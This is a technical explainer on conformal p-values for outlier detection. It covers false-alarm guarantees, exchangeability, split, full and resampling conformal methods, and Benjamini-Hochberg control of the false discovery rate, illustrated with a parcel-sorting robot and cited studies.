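# Conformal p-values and false-alarm guarantees for outlier detection

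## What a false-alarm guarantee says

Outlier detection means deciding whether a new case belongs with a collection of normal ones. Most detectors compute a novelty score, a number that grows as a case looks more unusual. Conformal methods turn this score into a decision with a known limit on false alarms by ranking it among the scores of cases already known to be normal. They do this without assuming any particular shape for the data's distribution.

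Suppose a robot arm sorts parcels under a learned policy, which is a rule learned from data that picks the next action from camera images. The policy also outputs a novelty score, and on one run the score is 7.3. The operator has to decide whether to stop the arm, but the score alone doesn't help. It might be the distance from the current image to the nearest training image in some internal representation. Such a distance has no natural scale, so 7.3 could be alarming for this policy and ordinary for another. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes how people usually pick a threshold by intuition or by looking at a plot, and learn how often it flags normal cases only once the system is running.

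Suppose the operator also has a calibration set of 99 earlier normal runs that were kept out of training. Two of them scored 7.3 or higher, so the new run has the third-highest of the 100 scores, including its own, and its conformal p-value is 3/100 = 0.03. If the new run is just another normal run, it had about a 3% chance of ranking that high. An operator can base a policy on this number, but it is easy to read too much into it.

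### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The null hypothesis, meaning the statement under test, is that the new run is an inlier. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) defines an inlier as a case from the same distribution as the reference data. An outlier is a case from any other distribution. These definitions depend on where a case came from, not how it looks, so an inlier can look strange and an outlier can look ordinary.

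A p-value is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the data, with one property: if the null hypothesis is true, then for every t between 0 and 1,

$$P(p \le t) \le t.$$

The false-alarm guarantee follows from this property. If the operator fixes a level α before seeing the run and flags the run whenever p ≤ α, an inlier has a probability of at most α of being flagged. This probability is averaged over the draw of both the calibration runs and the new run. The run with score 7.3 is flagged at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.02.

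This property comes from the ranking procedure and does not require a good score. A score that was pure noise would still give valid p-values and keep false alarms within the limit, but it would detect almost no outliers. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) illustrates this by using conformal p-values to classify iris flowers by sepal length. The method tests each of two species as a null hypothesis and keeps any species it does not reject. It was run on 1,000 random samples of 25 flowers with three different scores, at a level that allowed errors 8% of the time. The three scores led to 41, 82 and 43 errors, so the limit held to within chance. The usefulness of the answers depended on the score, as the method returned a single, correct species 164 times with the first score, 441 times with the second and 195 times with the third.

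### Exchangeability

The ranking argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Shafer and Vovk picture someone writing each observed value on a tile and shaking the tiles in a bag. Under exchangeability, a person who then sees all the values in the bag has no reason to think any one order more likely than another. The newest of 100 scores is therefore as likely to be the largest as the 40th largest (ties aside), and the p-value, which is really a rank, gets its meaning from these equal chances.

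Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. In another of Shafer and Vovk's examples, someone picks one of two bent coins at random and tosses it twice. One coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the other lands tails nine times in ten. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09, so the tosses are exchangeable. But two heads come up with probability 0.41, whereas independent tosses with the same overall share of heads would give 0.25. Conformal methods need only exchangeability, which is the weaker assumption.

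The parcel robot can meet the exchangeability requirement if its operator is careful. An episode is one whole run, and a step is a single observation and action within it. The operator freezes the policy, starts every episode from a fresh and independent draw of parcels, shuffles the finished episodes and sets some of them aside for calibration. A new episode that arises in the same way is exchangeable with the calibration episodes. If someone moves the camera before the new episode, shuffling the earlier ones does not make it exchangeable with them.

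Consecutive readings from a drifting sensor are not exchangeable. For example, a thermometer's reading might creep upward by a tenth of a degree a day, with the distance from its factory setting as the novelty score. After 99 days of calibration, the hundredth reading is nearly certain to have the highest score so far, whereas under exchangeability the chance would be one in a hundred. Its p-value is therefore tiny, as is the next day's, and the alarm keeps sounding even though the room has not changed.

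Two papers on applied monitors acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold exactly. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) sets a conformal alarm on sensors that monitor pedestrian flow, concedes that seasonal drift violates exchangeability, and adjusts the level as errors come in. It treats the finite-sample bound as an idealised target rather than a guarantee. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a failure monitor for robot policies on successful episodes. For tasks missing from the calibration set, it claims only that exchangeability holds approximately, because successful episodes produced similar score profiles on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. That is a decent reason to expect the threshold to carry over to tasks like those tested, though no theorem guarantees that it will.

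### Error rates from one table

Say the robot completes 1,000 episodes, 10 of them outliers, and the operator flags every episode with a p-value of 0.03 or less. That level allows an average of up to 29.7 flagged inliers (3% of 990), so the invented counts below use 30.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers | 30 | 960 | 990 |
| Outliers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

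The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the detector flags an inlier. In the table, it is 30 out of 990, or 3%. Other fields call it the false positive rate or the type I error rate. It is the only quantity in the table that the conformal guarantee limits. The rate means little unless its unit is stated, whether step, episode or single input. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which presents an attack detector, uses a level of 0.001. With a reading every ten seconds, that means a false alarm roughly every three hours.

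The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of inliers among the flagged cases, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. In this batch the share is 30 out of 38, or 79%, and the FDR is the average share over many such batches. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort, and it is often the figure that matters to whoever has to investigate the alarms. The gap between 3% and 79% arises because inliers outnumber outliers by 99 to 1, so even a small fraction of the inliers is more cases than nearly all of the outliers. It does not reflect an error in the detector. How many such alarms are worth investigating depends on how much effort each check takes and how much harm each failure does.

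*Power* is the probability that the detector flags an outlier, here 8 out of 10. No conformal guarantee sets a minimum power, because the method uses no examples of outliers and makes no assumption about them. Research on out-of-distribution detection, the machine-learning name for much the same task, often fixes the power first. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, describe a standard benchmark metric for which the evaluator sets the threshold to catch 95% of a known set of outliers and then measures the false-alarm rate. This works on a benchmark, where the outliers are known, but an operator who has never seen the outliers to come can only fix the false-alarm rate in advance and accept whatever power results.

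The *miss rate* is the probability that a case that needed an alarm gets none. It would be one minus power, or 20%, if the cases that needed an alarm were exactly the outliers, but usually they are not. The robot's operator wants to hear about failing episodes, so suppose 15 of the 1,000 episodes failed: 6 of the outliers (5 flagged, 1 not) and 9 of the inliers (1 flagged, 8 not). The alarm then missed 9 of the 15 failures, a miss rate of 60%, even with a false-alarm rate of 3% and a power of 80%.

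### What the guarantee leaves out

The chance that a case is normal depends not only on its p-value but also on how common outliers are and what scores they tend to get. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean a 3% chance that the case is normal. In the table, 38 episodes had a p-value of 0.03 or less, and 79% of them were normal. If half of the 1,000 episodes were outliers, with the same false-alarm rate and power, the detector would flag 15 inliers and 400 outliers, so under 4% of the flagged episodes would be normal. An episode's p-value would be the same in both scenarios, because it is computed by comparing the episode only with normal runs.

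The iris data give another way to see the mistake. For one particular flower, Shafer and Vovk obtained p-values of 0.08 for the species *setosa* and 0.32 for *versicolor* with their first score. With their second score the pair was 0.04 and 0.08, and with the third it was 0.08 and 1. The flower had to be one or the other, so if these were probabilities each pair would add up to one. They add up to 0.40, 0.12 and 1.08. (It was a *versicolor*.)

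A false-alarm probability belongs to a rule whose threshold is fixed beforehand, not to an individual alarm. Even specialists word this loosely. Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, write that the p-value corresponds to the probability of classifying an example "as anomalous when it is in fact not", which a reader could easily take as the chance that a particular alarm is false. The same paper then correctly states that if the examples are independent and come from one distribution, the frequency of false alarms among normal examples should come close to the threshold over time. Shafer and Vovk trace the distinction to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, for whom a confidence level was a full probability only before the data arrived. They explain it with a bet in which someone with a valid 95% method can safely offer 19-to-1 odds on its next prediction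 before seeing any data, but may well want to withdraw the offer afterwards.

A flagged case may also be harmless, because the null hypothesis is about where the case came from. A shipment in unfamiliar wrapping paper is an outlier even if the arm handles it without trouble. Of the 38 flagged episodes in the example, 32 ended well. In ship surveillance, the field Laxhammar and Falkman worked in, an unexpected stop may indicate smuggling, a hijacking or just an engine repair.

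The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. An episode can go unflagged because it is an outlier that the score doesn't detect, or because it is an inlier that fails anyway. If the robot has always dropped one wet parcel in fifty, and the calibration set contains such runs, the test treats dropping a wet parcel as normal. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates on successes alone, which changes the null hypothesis to "this run is like the successful ones". That is closer to what an operator wants to know, but a failure whose scores resemble those of a success will still pass. Lowering α to reduce false alarms can only increase the number of missed failures.

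### Origins

Conformal prediction was first developed to attach a measure of confidence to a classifier's output. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) credit its development in 1996–1999 to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik. Vovk had been a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, whose work on what makes a finite sequence random led to the idea of scoring how badly an example fits with the others. In *Learning by Transduction*, an early work whose online copy dates from 2013, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) already argue from permutations. They try both possible labels on a new example and measure how odd the completed data set looks each time. They then compare the chance that the prediction is wrong to the chance that a £1 lottery ticket wins a prize of about a given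 size. In a test on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, their method made 5 mistakes in 100 and an ordinary support-vector machine made 1, so the method's advantage was its measure of confidence. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou and Vovk's group introduced the version with a separate calibration set in 2002. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, which they published with Gammerman in 2005.

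Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman, at the University of Skövde in Sweden, used the method to raise alarms about unusual ship traffic in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010). Their paper *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (2011) claimed a "well-calibrated false alarm rate" for whole trajectories. They were interested in the long-run rate of alarms in a single stream of cases. In a 2021 preprint, published in 2023, Stephen Bates, Emmanuel Candès, Lihua Lei, Yaniv Romano and Matteo Sesia studied what happens when someone tests a large batch of cases against the same calibration set, as a bank does with its transactions. They proved that sharing the calibration set makes the p-values depend on one another, that this dependence invalidates some standard ways of combining them, and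 that a common procedure for controlling the FDR remains valid despite it. They also pointed out that a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets may be of little use to someone who has only one.

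## Turning a novelty score into a p-value

The simplest way to get a conformal p-value is the split procedure, which divides the normal cases into one group that trains the detector and another that calibrates it. Suppose the parcel robot's operator has 300 normal runs. The steps are:

1. Set 99 of the runs aside at random as the calibration set, and train the detector on the other 201.
2. Freeze the detector, so that its novelty score is a fixed function from here on.
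3. Score the n = 99 calibration runs.
4. Score the new run with the same function.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).
6. Flag the run if p is at most α, a level the operator chose beforehand.

Say the five highest of 99 calibration scores are 8.8, 7.6, 7.1, 6.4 and 6.1, and a new run scores 6.9. Three calibration scores are at least that large, so p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, and the operator flags the run at α = 0.05. At this α, the operator flags a run exactly when its score is above the fifth-highest calibration score, 6.1, so they can use 6.1 as a threshold on the raw score instead of counting again for every run.

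The comparison in the p-value formula has to match the direction of the score. Bates and colleagues use scores for which small values are unusual, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one. Novello and colleagues treat high scores as unusual, which requires counting the calibration scores at or above the new one, but their printed formula has the comparison reversed. If someone copied that formula into code, the most extreme outliers would get p-values near 1 and the alarm would never catch them. Testing on normal data alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because an inlier's rank from the bottom is just as evenly spread as its rank from the top.

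Hennhöfer and colleagues wrote a Python package, nonconform, that applies the procedure to an existing detector and converts its scores so that higher always means more unusual. It can also calibrate a detector that is already trained, if the user supplies normal cases that the detector was not trained on. They demonstrate the package on Shuttle, a public benchmark data set, using an Isolation Forest, which scores a case by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the others. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target FDR of 20%, 18% of the flagged cases were false alarms and the detector found 99% of the outliers. This was a single run on an easy data set, so it shows little beyond the fact that the software works.

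### The rank argument

The proof of the false-alarm guarantee is short. Take the trained detector as given, and write $S_1, \dots, S_n$ for the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ for the new one. If the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, their scores are exchangeable too, because the same function produced all of them. Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and let

$$R = 1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}$$

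be the new score's place among all n + 1 scores, counted from the top. Exchangeability makes every place equally likely, so R takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). The p-value is R/(n + 1), and it is at most α when R is at most α(n + 1). Rounding that down to a whole number of places gives

$$P(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the probability of a false alarm is exactly 5/100. With 50 runs it is 2/51, or about 3.9%, because the p-value is always a multiple of 1/51 and 2/51 is the largest multiple that doesn't exceed 0.05. An operator who wants the probability to equal α can choose the number of calibration runs, n, so that α(n + 1) is a whole number.

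The proof does not depend on the quality of the detector. The limit holds on average over calibration sets, so with a particular set of 99 the false-alarm rate may be somewhat above or below 5%.

### The added ones, and ties

The formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator to count the new run itself. Without this correction, p would be the share of calibration scores that reach the new score, which is too small. An inlier outranks all the calibration runs with probability 1/(n + 1), and its p-value would then be zero, low enough to flag it at any level. The error is largest for small calibration sets. With 20 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the uncorrected rule flags a run when at most one calibration score reaches its score, which happens for 2 inliers in 21, or 9.5%. The correct rule flags a run only when no calibration score reaches its score, which happens for 1 inlier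 in 21, or 4.8%.

Scores often tie in practice. Suppose a detector counts how many of ten warning signs a run shows, and 90 of the 99 calibration runs show none and 9 show one. A new run with one sign gets p = (1 + 9)/100 = 0.10, and a run with two signs gets p = 0.01. The formula counts ties as if they ranked above the new run, so a tie can only raise the p-value.

A small change to the proof shows that the guarantee still holds. Let the count for each of the n + 1 runs be the number of scores at least as large as its own, including its own. At most k runs can have a count of k or less, because the count for the lowest-scoring of those runs includes all of them. By exchangeability, the new run has a count of k or less with probability at most k/(n + 1).

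Ties therefore cost power but not validity. In the example, an alarm at α = 0.05 ignores every run with only one warning sign, and its real false-alarm rate is probably closer to 1% than to 5%. Randomised tie-breaking recovers the difference. It draws a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and computes

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : S_i > S_{n+1}\} + U\,(1 + \#\{i : S_i = S_{n+1}\})}{n+1}.$$

For an inlier, this p-value is exactly uniform, so the false-alarm rate is exactly α. A run with one warning sign now gets p = 0.10 × U, and the alarm goes off for half of such runs. However, two identical runs can get different decisions only because they drew different values of U, which is hard to defend to the person who has to act on the alarm. Exact uniformity is more useful for methods that accumulate evidence over a long stream of p-values than for an operator deciding about a single run.

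### The smallest possible p-value

With n calibration cases, a split-conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however strange the new run is. So an alarm at α = 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration cases, one at α = 0.01 needs 99, and one at α = 0.001 needs 999. With 998 cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/999, just over 0.001, so an alarm at α = 0.001 can never go off. It would still satisfy its guarantee because it would raise no false alarms.

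These are bare minimums. With 999 cases at α = 0.001, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one odd but normal run can raise it above the scores of most real outliers. With 9,999 cases, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and a single run affects it less. For the parcel robot, a case is a whole episode. If an episode takes five minutes, collecting 999 takes about 83 hours of normal operation, all after the detector and the policy have stopped changing.

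There are two ways around the floor, but neither is as good as more data. One is randomisation, which makes smaller p-values possible even when there are no ties. With 99 calibration runs, a new run that outranks them all gets p = U/100, which is at most 0.001 one time in ten. An alarm set at 0.001 therefore sounds for only a random tenth of such runs.

The other is to smooth the calibration scores. The nonconform package has an option that fits a density curve to them and computes the p-value from the curve, which can give arbitrarily small p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that this option is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee. There are no data above the highest calibration score, so a p-value from that region depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

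### Choosing a score and keeping it fixed

Any fixed score gives valid p-values, but power varies widely between scores. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, applied three detectors to eight benchmark data sets with a target FDR of 10%. On Musk, which has 166 measurements per case, a nearest-neighbour detector with split calibration found every outlier, while Isolation Forest with the same calibration found 8%. On Thyroid, which has six measurements per case, Isolation Forest found 54%, while the nearest-neighbour detector found at most 7% under any form of calibration tested. The FDR stayed below 10% in all of these cases, so false alarms alone could not distinguish the useful detectors from the nearly useless ones.

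Classification shows the same pattern, as it did with the iris flowers. In 2024, Novello and colleagues used six different scores to build sets of possible labels for photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The sets were meant to include the true class at least 99.5% of the time. With a score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from a class average relative to the spread of the class, the sets held 1.85 classes on average. The average was 2.44 with the classifier's own output probabilities and 9.57 with a score called Gram.

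It is therefore worth comparing several detectors, but the operator has to finish the comparison before calibration starts, using the training runs and any recorded failures. The operator can't calculate p-values for a new run with ten detectors and keep the lowest, because if the ten rankings were unrelated, an inlier would get at least one p-value of 0.05 or less about 40% of the time.

The scoring rule must not adapt to the calibration cases either. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest run in the detector's memory, and someone stores the calibration runs there by mistake. Each calibration run then scores zero, because the nearest stored run is itself. Any new run, however ordinary, scores higher than all 99 and gets p = 0.01, so at α = 0.05 the alarm goes off every time. A neural network trained on its calibration cases has a milder form of this problem, because it gives those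 cases scores that are slightly too low and fresh inliers then rank too high.

Conformal p-values require a score function that stays fixed after training. Some detectors break this rule by design, because the score they give one case depends on which other cases they are scoring. Hennhöfer and colleagues list five such detectors in PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection: COPOD, ECOD, LOCI, SOS and COF. P-values from these detectors are invalid, and so is any FDR guarantee built on them. Any processing before the score must also be the same for calibration and new cases. If an engineer changes how the robot's software crops its camera images, the operator has to score the calibration runs again with the new version before trusting another p-value.

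### Making more of the normal cases

Splitting takes little computing time, but it leaves less data for both training and calibration. The robot's detector learns from only 201 of the 300 runs, and its p-values come in steps of 0.01, whereas 300 calibration runs would allow steps of about 0.003. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, also point out that a different random split can change which cases are flagged, and that someone could exploit this by trying splits until the result suits them.

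One remedy is to repeat the split many times and combine the results. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023) does this with e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the case is an inlier. Averaging e-values gives another e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, whereas averaging p-values may not give a valid p-value. The combined result is more stable, and the FDR guarantee still holds. But Lee and colleagues note that averaging can hide an outlier that only some of the splits detect.

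**Full conformal** methods don't split the normal runs into training and calibration sets. The operator adds the new run to the 300 normal ones and trains the detector on all 301, without marking which is new. The detector then scores all 301 runs, and the new run's rank gives the p-value. Training on the calibration and test cases is allowed here as long as the order of the runs doesn't affect the resulting detector. The scores are then exchangeable, and the rank argument still holds. Every normal run serves for both training and calibration, so the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/301.

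However, this requires retraining the detector for each new run. The training data also includes the new run, so if that run is an outlier, a flexible detector may learn to treat it as normal. Scoring each run with a detector trained on the other 300 avoids this problem but requires 301 trainings per new run. Training once on the normal runs and a whole batch of new ones takes less computation, but the batch may contain several outliers, which can distort the detector.

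Each of these p-values is valid by itself. For a whole batch, the most common FDR procedure keeps its guarantee when all the new cases share one trained detector. Lee and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when each new case has its own detector, and they use e-values to restore it. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) had already noted that full conformal p-values generally lack the kind of dependence on which the standard proof relies. As a compromise, its own method, AdaDetect, still splits the normal cases but trains a classifier to tell one part of them from a mixture of the calibration cases and the new cases. The training uses no information about which cases in the mixture are new, so the ranks remain valid.

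Lee and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations with 150 normal cases, 50 measurements per case and a target FDR of 10%. Full conformal detection with one shared training found the most outliers at every signal strength they tried, and AdaDetect found the fewest. Splitting is at a particular disadvantage when data are this scarce. They also ran a test on real data with more normal cases, using 2,000 harmless prompts to a language model and batches of 100 new prompts, 20 of them malicious. For this test they used a version that picks and blends detectors separately for each prompt. It generally found more of the malicious prompts than split calibration did, even when split calibration used whichever single detector turned out best in hindsight. These comparisons are Lee and colleagues' own, but they suggest that the gain isn't confined to tiny data sets.

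**Resampling** methods use the same runs for training and calibration, without retraining for every new run. In the cross-conformal version, the operator divides the 300 runs into, say, ten groups and trains ten detectors, each on nine of the groups. Each detector scores the group left out of its training, so all 300 runs get a calibration score. The jackknife leaves out one run at a time, which requires 300 detectors. The bootstrap trains each detector on a random sample drawn with replacement and scores each run with the detectors whose samples did not include it. Each sample misses about 37% of the runs.

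Each method comes in two versions that differ in how they score the new run. The basic version trains one more detector on all the normal runs and uses that. The "plus" version keeps the earlier detectors, and compares the new run with each calibration run under a detector that did not train on either. With $s_{-i}$ for the score of a detector that did not train on run i, and N normal runs, its p-value is

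$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le N : s_{-i}(X_i) \ge s_{-i}(X_{\text{new}})\}}{N+1}.$$

The plus version compares scores computed in a comparable way, but the rank argument no longer applies because only the normal runs are used in training. Hennhöfer and Preisach claim no finite-sample guarantee for any of these methods and describe the results as heuristic approximations.

For the plus version of the jackknife, a weaker bound holds if training doesn't depend on the order of the runs. In the proof, each pair of the N + 1 runs is scored by a detector trained without either of them, and the run with the lower score takes a loss (both do if they tie). A new run has p ≤ k/(N + 1) only if it has at most k − 1 losses. At most 2k − 1 runs can have so few, because every comparison between two of them gives at least one of them a loss. By exchangeability, a new inlier is among them with probability at most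 (2k − 1)/(N + 1), so the false-alarm rate stays below 2α. The method takes its name from the jackknife+ for prediction intervals, which the same argument supports.

| Method, with N normal cases | Times the detector trains | Smallest p-value | Proved limit on the false-alarm rate, one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, with n cases for calibration | 1 | 1/(n + 1) | α |
| Full conformal, separate training | 1 per new case | 1/(N + 1) | α |
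| Full conformal, shared training | 1 per batch | 1/(N + 1) | α |
| Cross-conformal, K groups | K, plus 1 in the basic version | 1/(N + 1) | None at level α |
| Jackknife | N, plus 1 in the basic version | 1/(N + 1) | 2α in the plus version |
| Bootstrap, K samples | K, plus 1 in the basic version | 1/(N + 1) | None at level α |

In practice the resampling methods mostly worked well. Hennhöfer and Preisach drew 25 sets of normal cases from each benchmark and tried each one on 100 test sets. The resampling methods improved detection most where data were scarce. On WBC, which has 223 cases, split calibration left about 50 cases for ranking, and the nearest-neighbour detector found 7% of the outliers. The resampling methods raised this to between 58% and 65%, and the FDR stayed under the 10% target. On Satellite, with 6,435 cases, Isolation Forest found between 39% and 40% of the outliers with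 every method.

The only clear failure was the basic bootstrap on Musk with a detector built from an ensemble of nearest-neighbour models, which had an FDR of 18.9% against the target of 10%. The plus version had an FDR of 7.6% with the same detector and data. A few other averages were slightly above 10%, but by no more than chance would explain. The failure is a good reason to prefer the plus versions, and to test any resampling method on spare normal cases before relying on it, since its theory gives no way to predict which detector and data set will go wrong.

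For an operator with thousands of normal cases, splitting loses little and keeps the exact guarantee. Bates and colleagues also proved their guarantees about a single calibration set for this version, because their proofs need the calibration scores to be independent. With a few hundred cases and a detector that trains in seconds, full conformal methods are worth the computing time. They are rarely practical when the score comes from a large neural network, as in most robot policies, because the network would have to be retrained for every episode.

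### Conformal corrections on standard benchmarks

Published comparisons of out-of-distribution detectors also depend on finite samples. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier, so 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect separation. Computing it requires the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which researchers estimate from a limited number of normal test images. Novello and colleagues asked in a 2024 study how much a detector's AUROC would fall if they replaced these estimates with cautious ones. They used a correction from Bates and colleagues that raises the estimates enough that, with a probability the user chooses, none of them is below the true false-alarm rate.

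The correction was applied to 18 detectors from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, using image classifiers trained on three collections of photographs. Setting it to give 99% confidence that the false-alarm rate was not understated lowered AUROC by roughly one or two points. For outliers that resembled the CIFAR-10 training images, the best detector fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. With CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the top three detectors scored 81.0%, 81.0% and 80.8% before the correction and 79.6%, 79.5% and 79.4% after.

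So the correction is several times larger than the gaps between the leading methods. The ranking can still be right, because all the detectors were tested on the same images and the correction lowered their scores by similar amounts. But a lead of a fraction of a point is small compared with the uncertainty in each score. On ADBench, a collection of mostly smaller data sets, the corrections were larger and varied more, even though the required certainty was only 95%.

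The correction leaves the detectors unchanged, so the lost points come from a more cautious estimate, not from missed outliers. It adjusts only the false-alarm rate, which is one of the two rates that determine the AUROC. The other, the share of outliers caught at each threshold, is still as measured on the benchmark's own outliers. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, small even for 2024, so the AUROC values are a poor guide to how newer detectors would perform. The size of the correction should carry over better, because it depends mainly on how many normal cases are available for testing.

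## Testing many cases at once

Suppose the parcel robot completes 1,000 runs in a week, all of them inliers, and the operator flags every run with a p-value of 0.05 or less. On average, this produces 50 false alarms, and someone has to watch the recording of each one, even though the guarantee has held for every run.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. The operator then flags a run only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and the chance of any false alarm in the batch is at most 5%. This threshold is very strict, and a conformal p-value can't get that low without at least 19,999 calibration runs. Most operators can accept some false alarms as long as most of the flagged runs are worth checking, so they instead limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of inliers among the flagged runs.

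### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The standard way to control the FDR is the procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, usually called BH. It takes the p-values of m cases and a target FDR of α:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k the limit αk/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag the k cases with the smallest p-values, or none if no p-value meets its limit.

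Here is the procedure on ten invented p-values from 99 calibration runs, with α = 0.1.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit αk/m | Within the limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.08 | No | No |
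| 9 | 0.71 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No | No |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 3, so BH flags the first three runs. That includes the run at rank 2, even though its p-value is above its limit. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 would have flagged a fourth run.

*Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* explains the rule as an estimate of the share of false alarms. If all ten runs were inliers, about 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 of them would have a p-value of 0.03 or less. Three runs do, so the estimated share of false alarms at that cutoff is 0.3/3, or 10%. At a cutoff of 0.05 it is 0.5/4, or 12.5%, which is over the target. BH uses the largest cutoff at which this estimate is at most α.

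If every run in a batch is an inlier, every flag is a false alarm, so the FDR equals the probability of flagging at least one run. In a week of 1,000 runs that are all inliers, BH at α = 0.1 therefore has at least a 90% chance of raising no alarm. BH needs all the p-values before it can flag any run, so it suits a weekly review of recordings better than stopping the arm mid-run. Cases that arrive one by one need different procedures.

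### Why the p-values depend on one another

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values from the same calibration set are dependent, because a single calibration run with a very high score raises the p-value of almost every new run.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for two new inliers. Ninety-nine calibration scores without ties divide the number line into 100 gaps. The first inlier's score is equally likely to land in any of them, and the gap determines its p-value. That score splits its gap in two, making 101 gaps, and the second inlier's score is equally likely to land in any of these. So the second inlier has a 2/101 chance of the same p-value as the first and a 1/101 chance of each of the other 99 values. We would get the same chances by copying the first p-value with probability 1/101 and otherwise drawing a new one independently.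 The correlation between the two p-values is therefore 1/101, or 1/(n + 2) for n calibration scores. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation stays the same after any transformation of the p-values, for example into "flagged" and "not flagged".

A correlation of 0.01 looks negligible, but a batch of 1,000 runs contains nearly half a million pairs. If v is the variance of some function of one inlier's p-value, then the variance of its sum over m inliers is

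$$m\,v\left(1 + \frac{m-1}{n+2}\right).$$

The number of false alarms varies more when p-values share a calibration set than when they are independent. At a cutoff of 0.05, the expected number among 1,000 inliers is 50 in both cases, but the standard deviation is about 7 with independent p-values and about 23 with p-values that share 99 calibration runs. With the shared runs, 80 false alarms would not be very surprising.

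### Why BH still works

The dependence runs in a single direction. Higher calibration scores make all the p-values larger and lower ones make them all smaller. Statisticians call the relevant property positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS. Call a set of possible p-value lists "increasing" if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of the set. The p-values are PRDS on the inliers if, for every inlier i and every increasing set A, the probability

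$$P\big((p_1,\dots,p_m)\in A \mid p_i = x\big)$$

never falls as x rises. In other words, learning that one inlier has a larger p-value never makes it less likely that the p-values as a whole are large.

Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH controls the FDR under PRDS. Let R be the number of cases that BH flags. If R = k, BH has flagged inlier i exactly when $p_i \le \alpha k/m$, and this inlier then adds 1/k to the share of false alarms. Its expected contribution is

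$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{k}\,P\Big(R=k,\ p_i\le \frac{\alpha k}{m}\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} P\Big(R=k \,\Big|\, p_i\le \frac{\alpha k}{m}\Big),$$

because a valid p-value satisfies $P(p_i \le \alpha k/m) \le \alpha k/m$. If the condition on $p_i$ were the same in every term, the probabilities on the right would add up to at most 1. The condition loosens as k grows, but PRDS keeps the sum under control. To see this, write each term as P(R ≤ k) minus P(R ≤ k − 1), both under the condition for k. Larger p-values mean fewer flags, so under PRDS the first of these probabilities can only grow if the condition for k + 1 replaces the condition for k. After that replacement, neighbouring terms cancel and at most 1 remains.

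Each inlier therefore contributes at most α/m to the FDR. If π₀ is the share of inliers in the batch, there are π₀m of them, and the FDR is at most π₀α. In a batch with 990 inliers out of 1,000, BH at α = 0.1 has an FDR of at most 9.9%.

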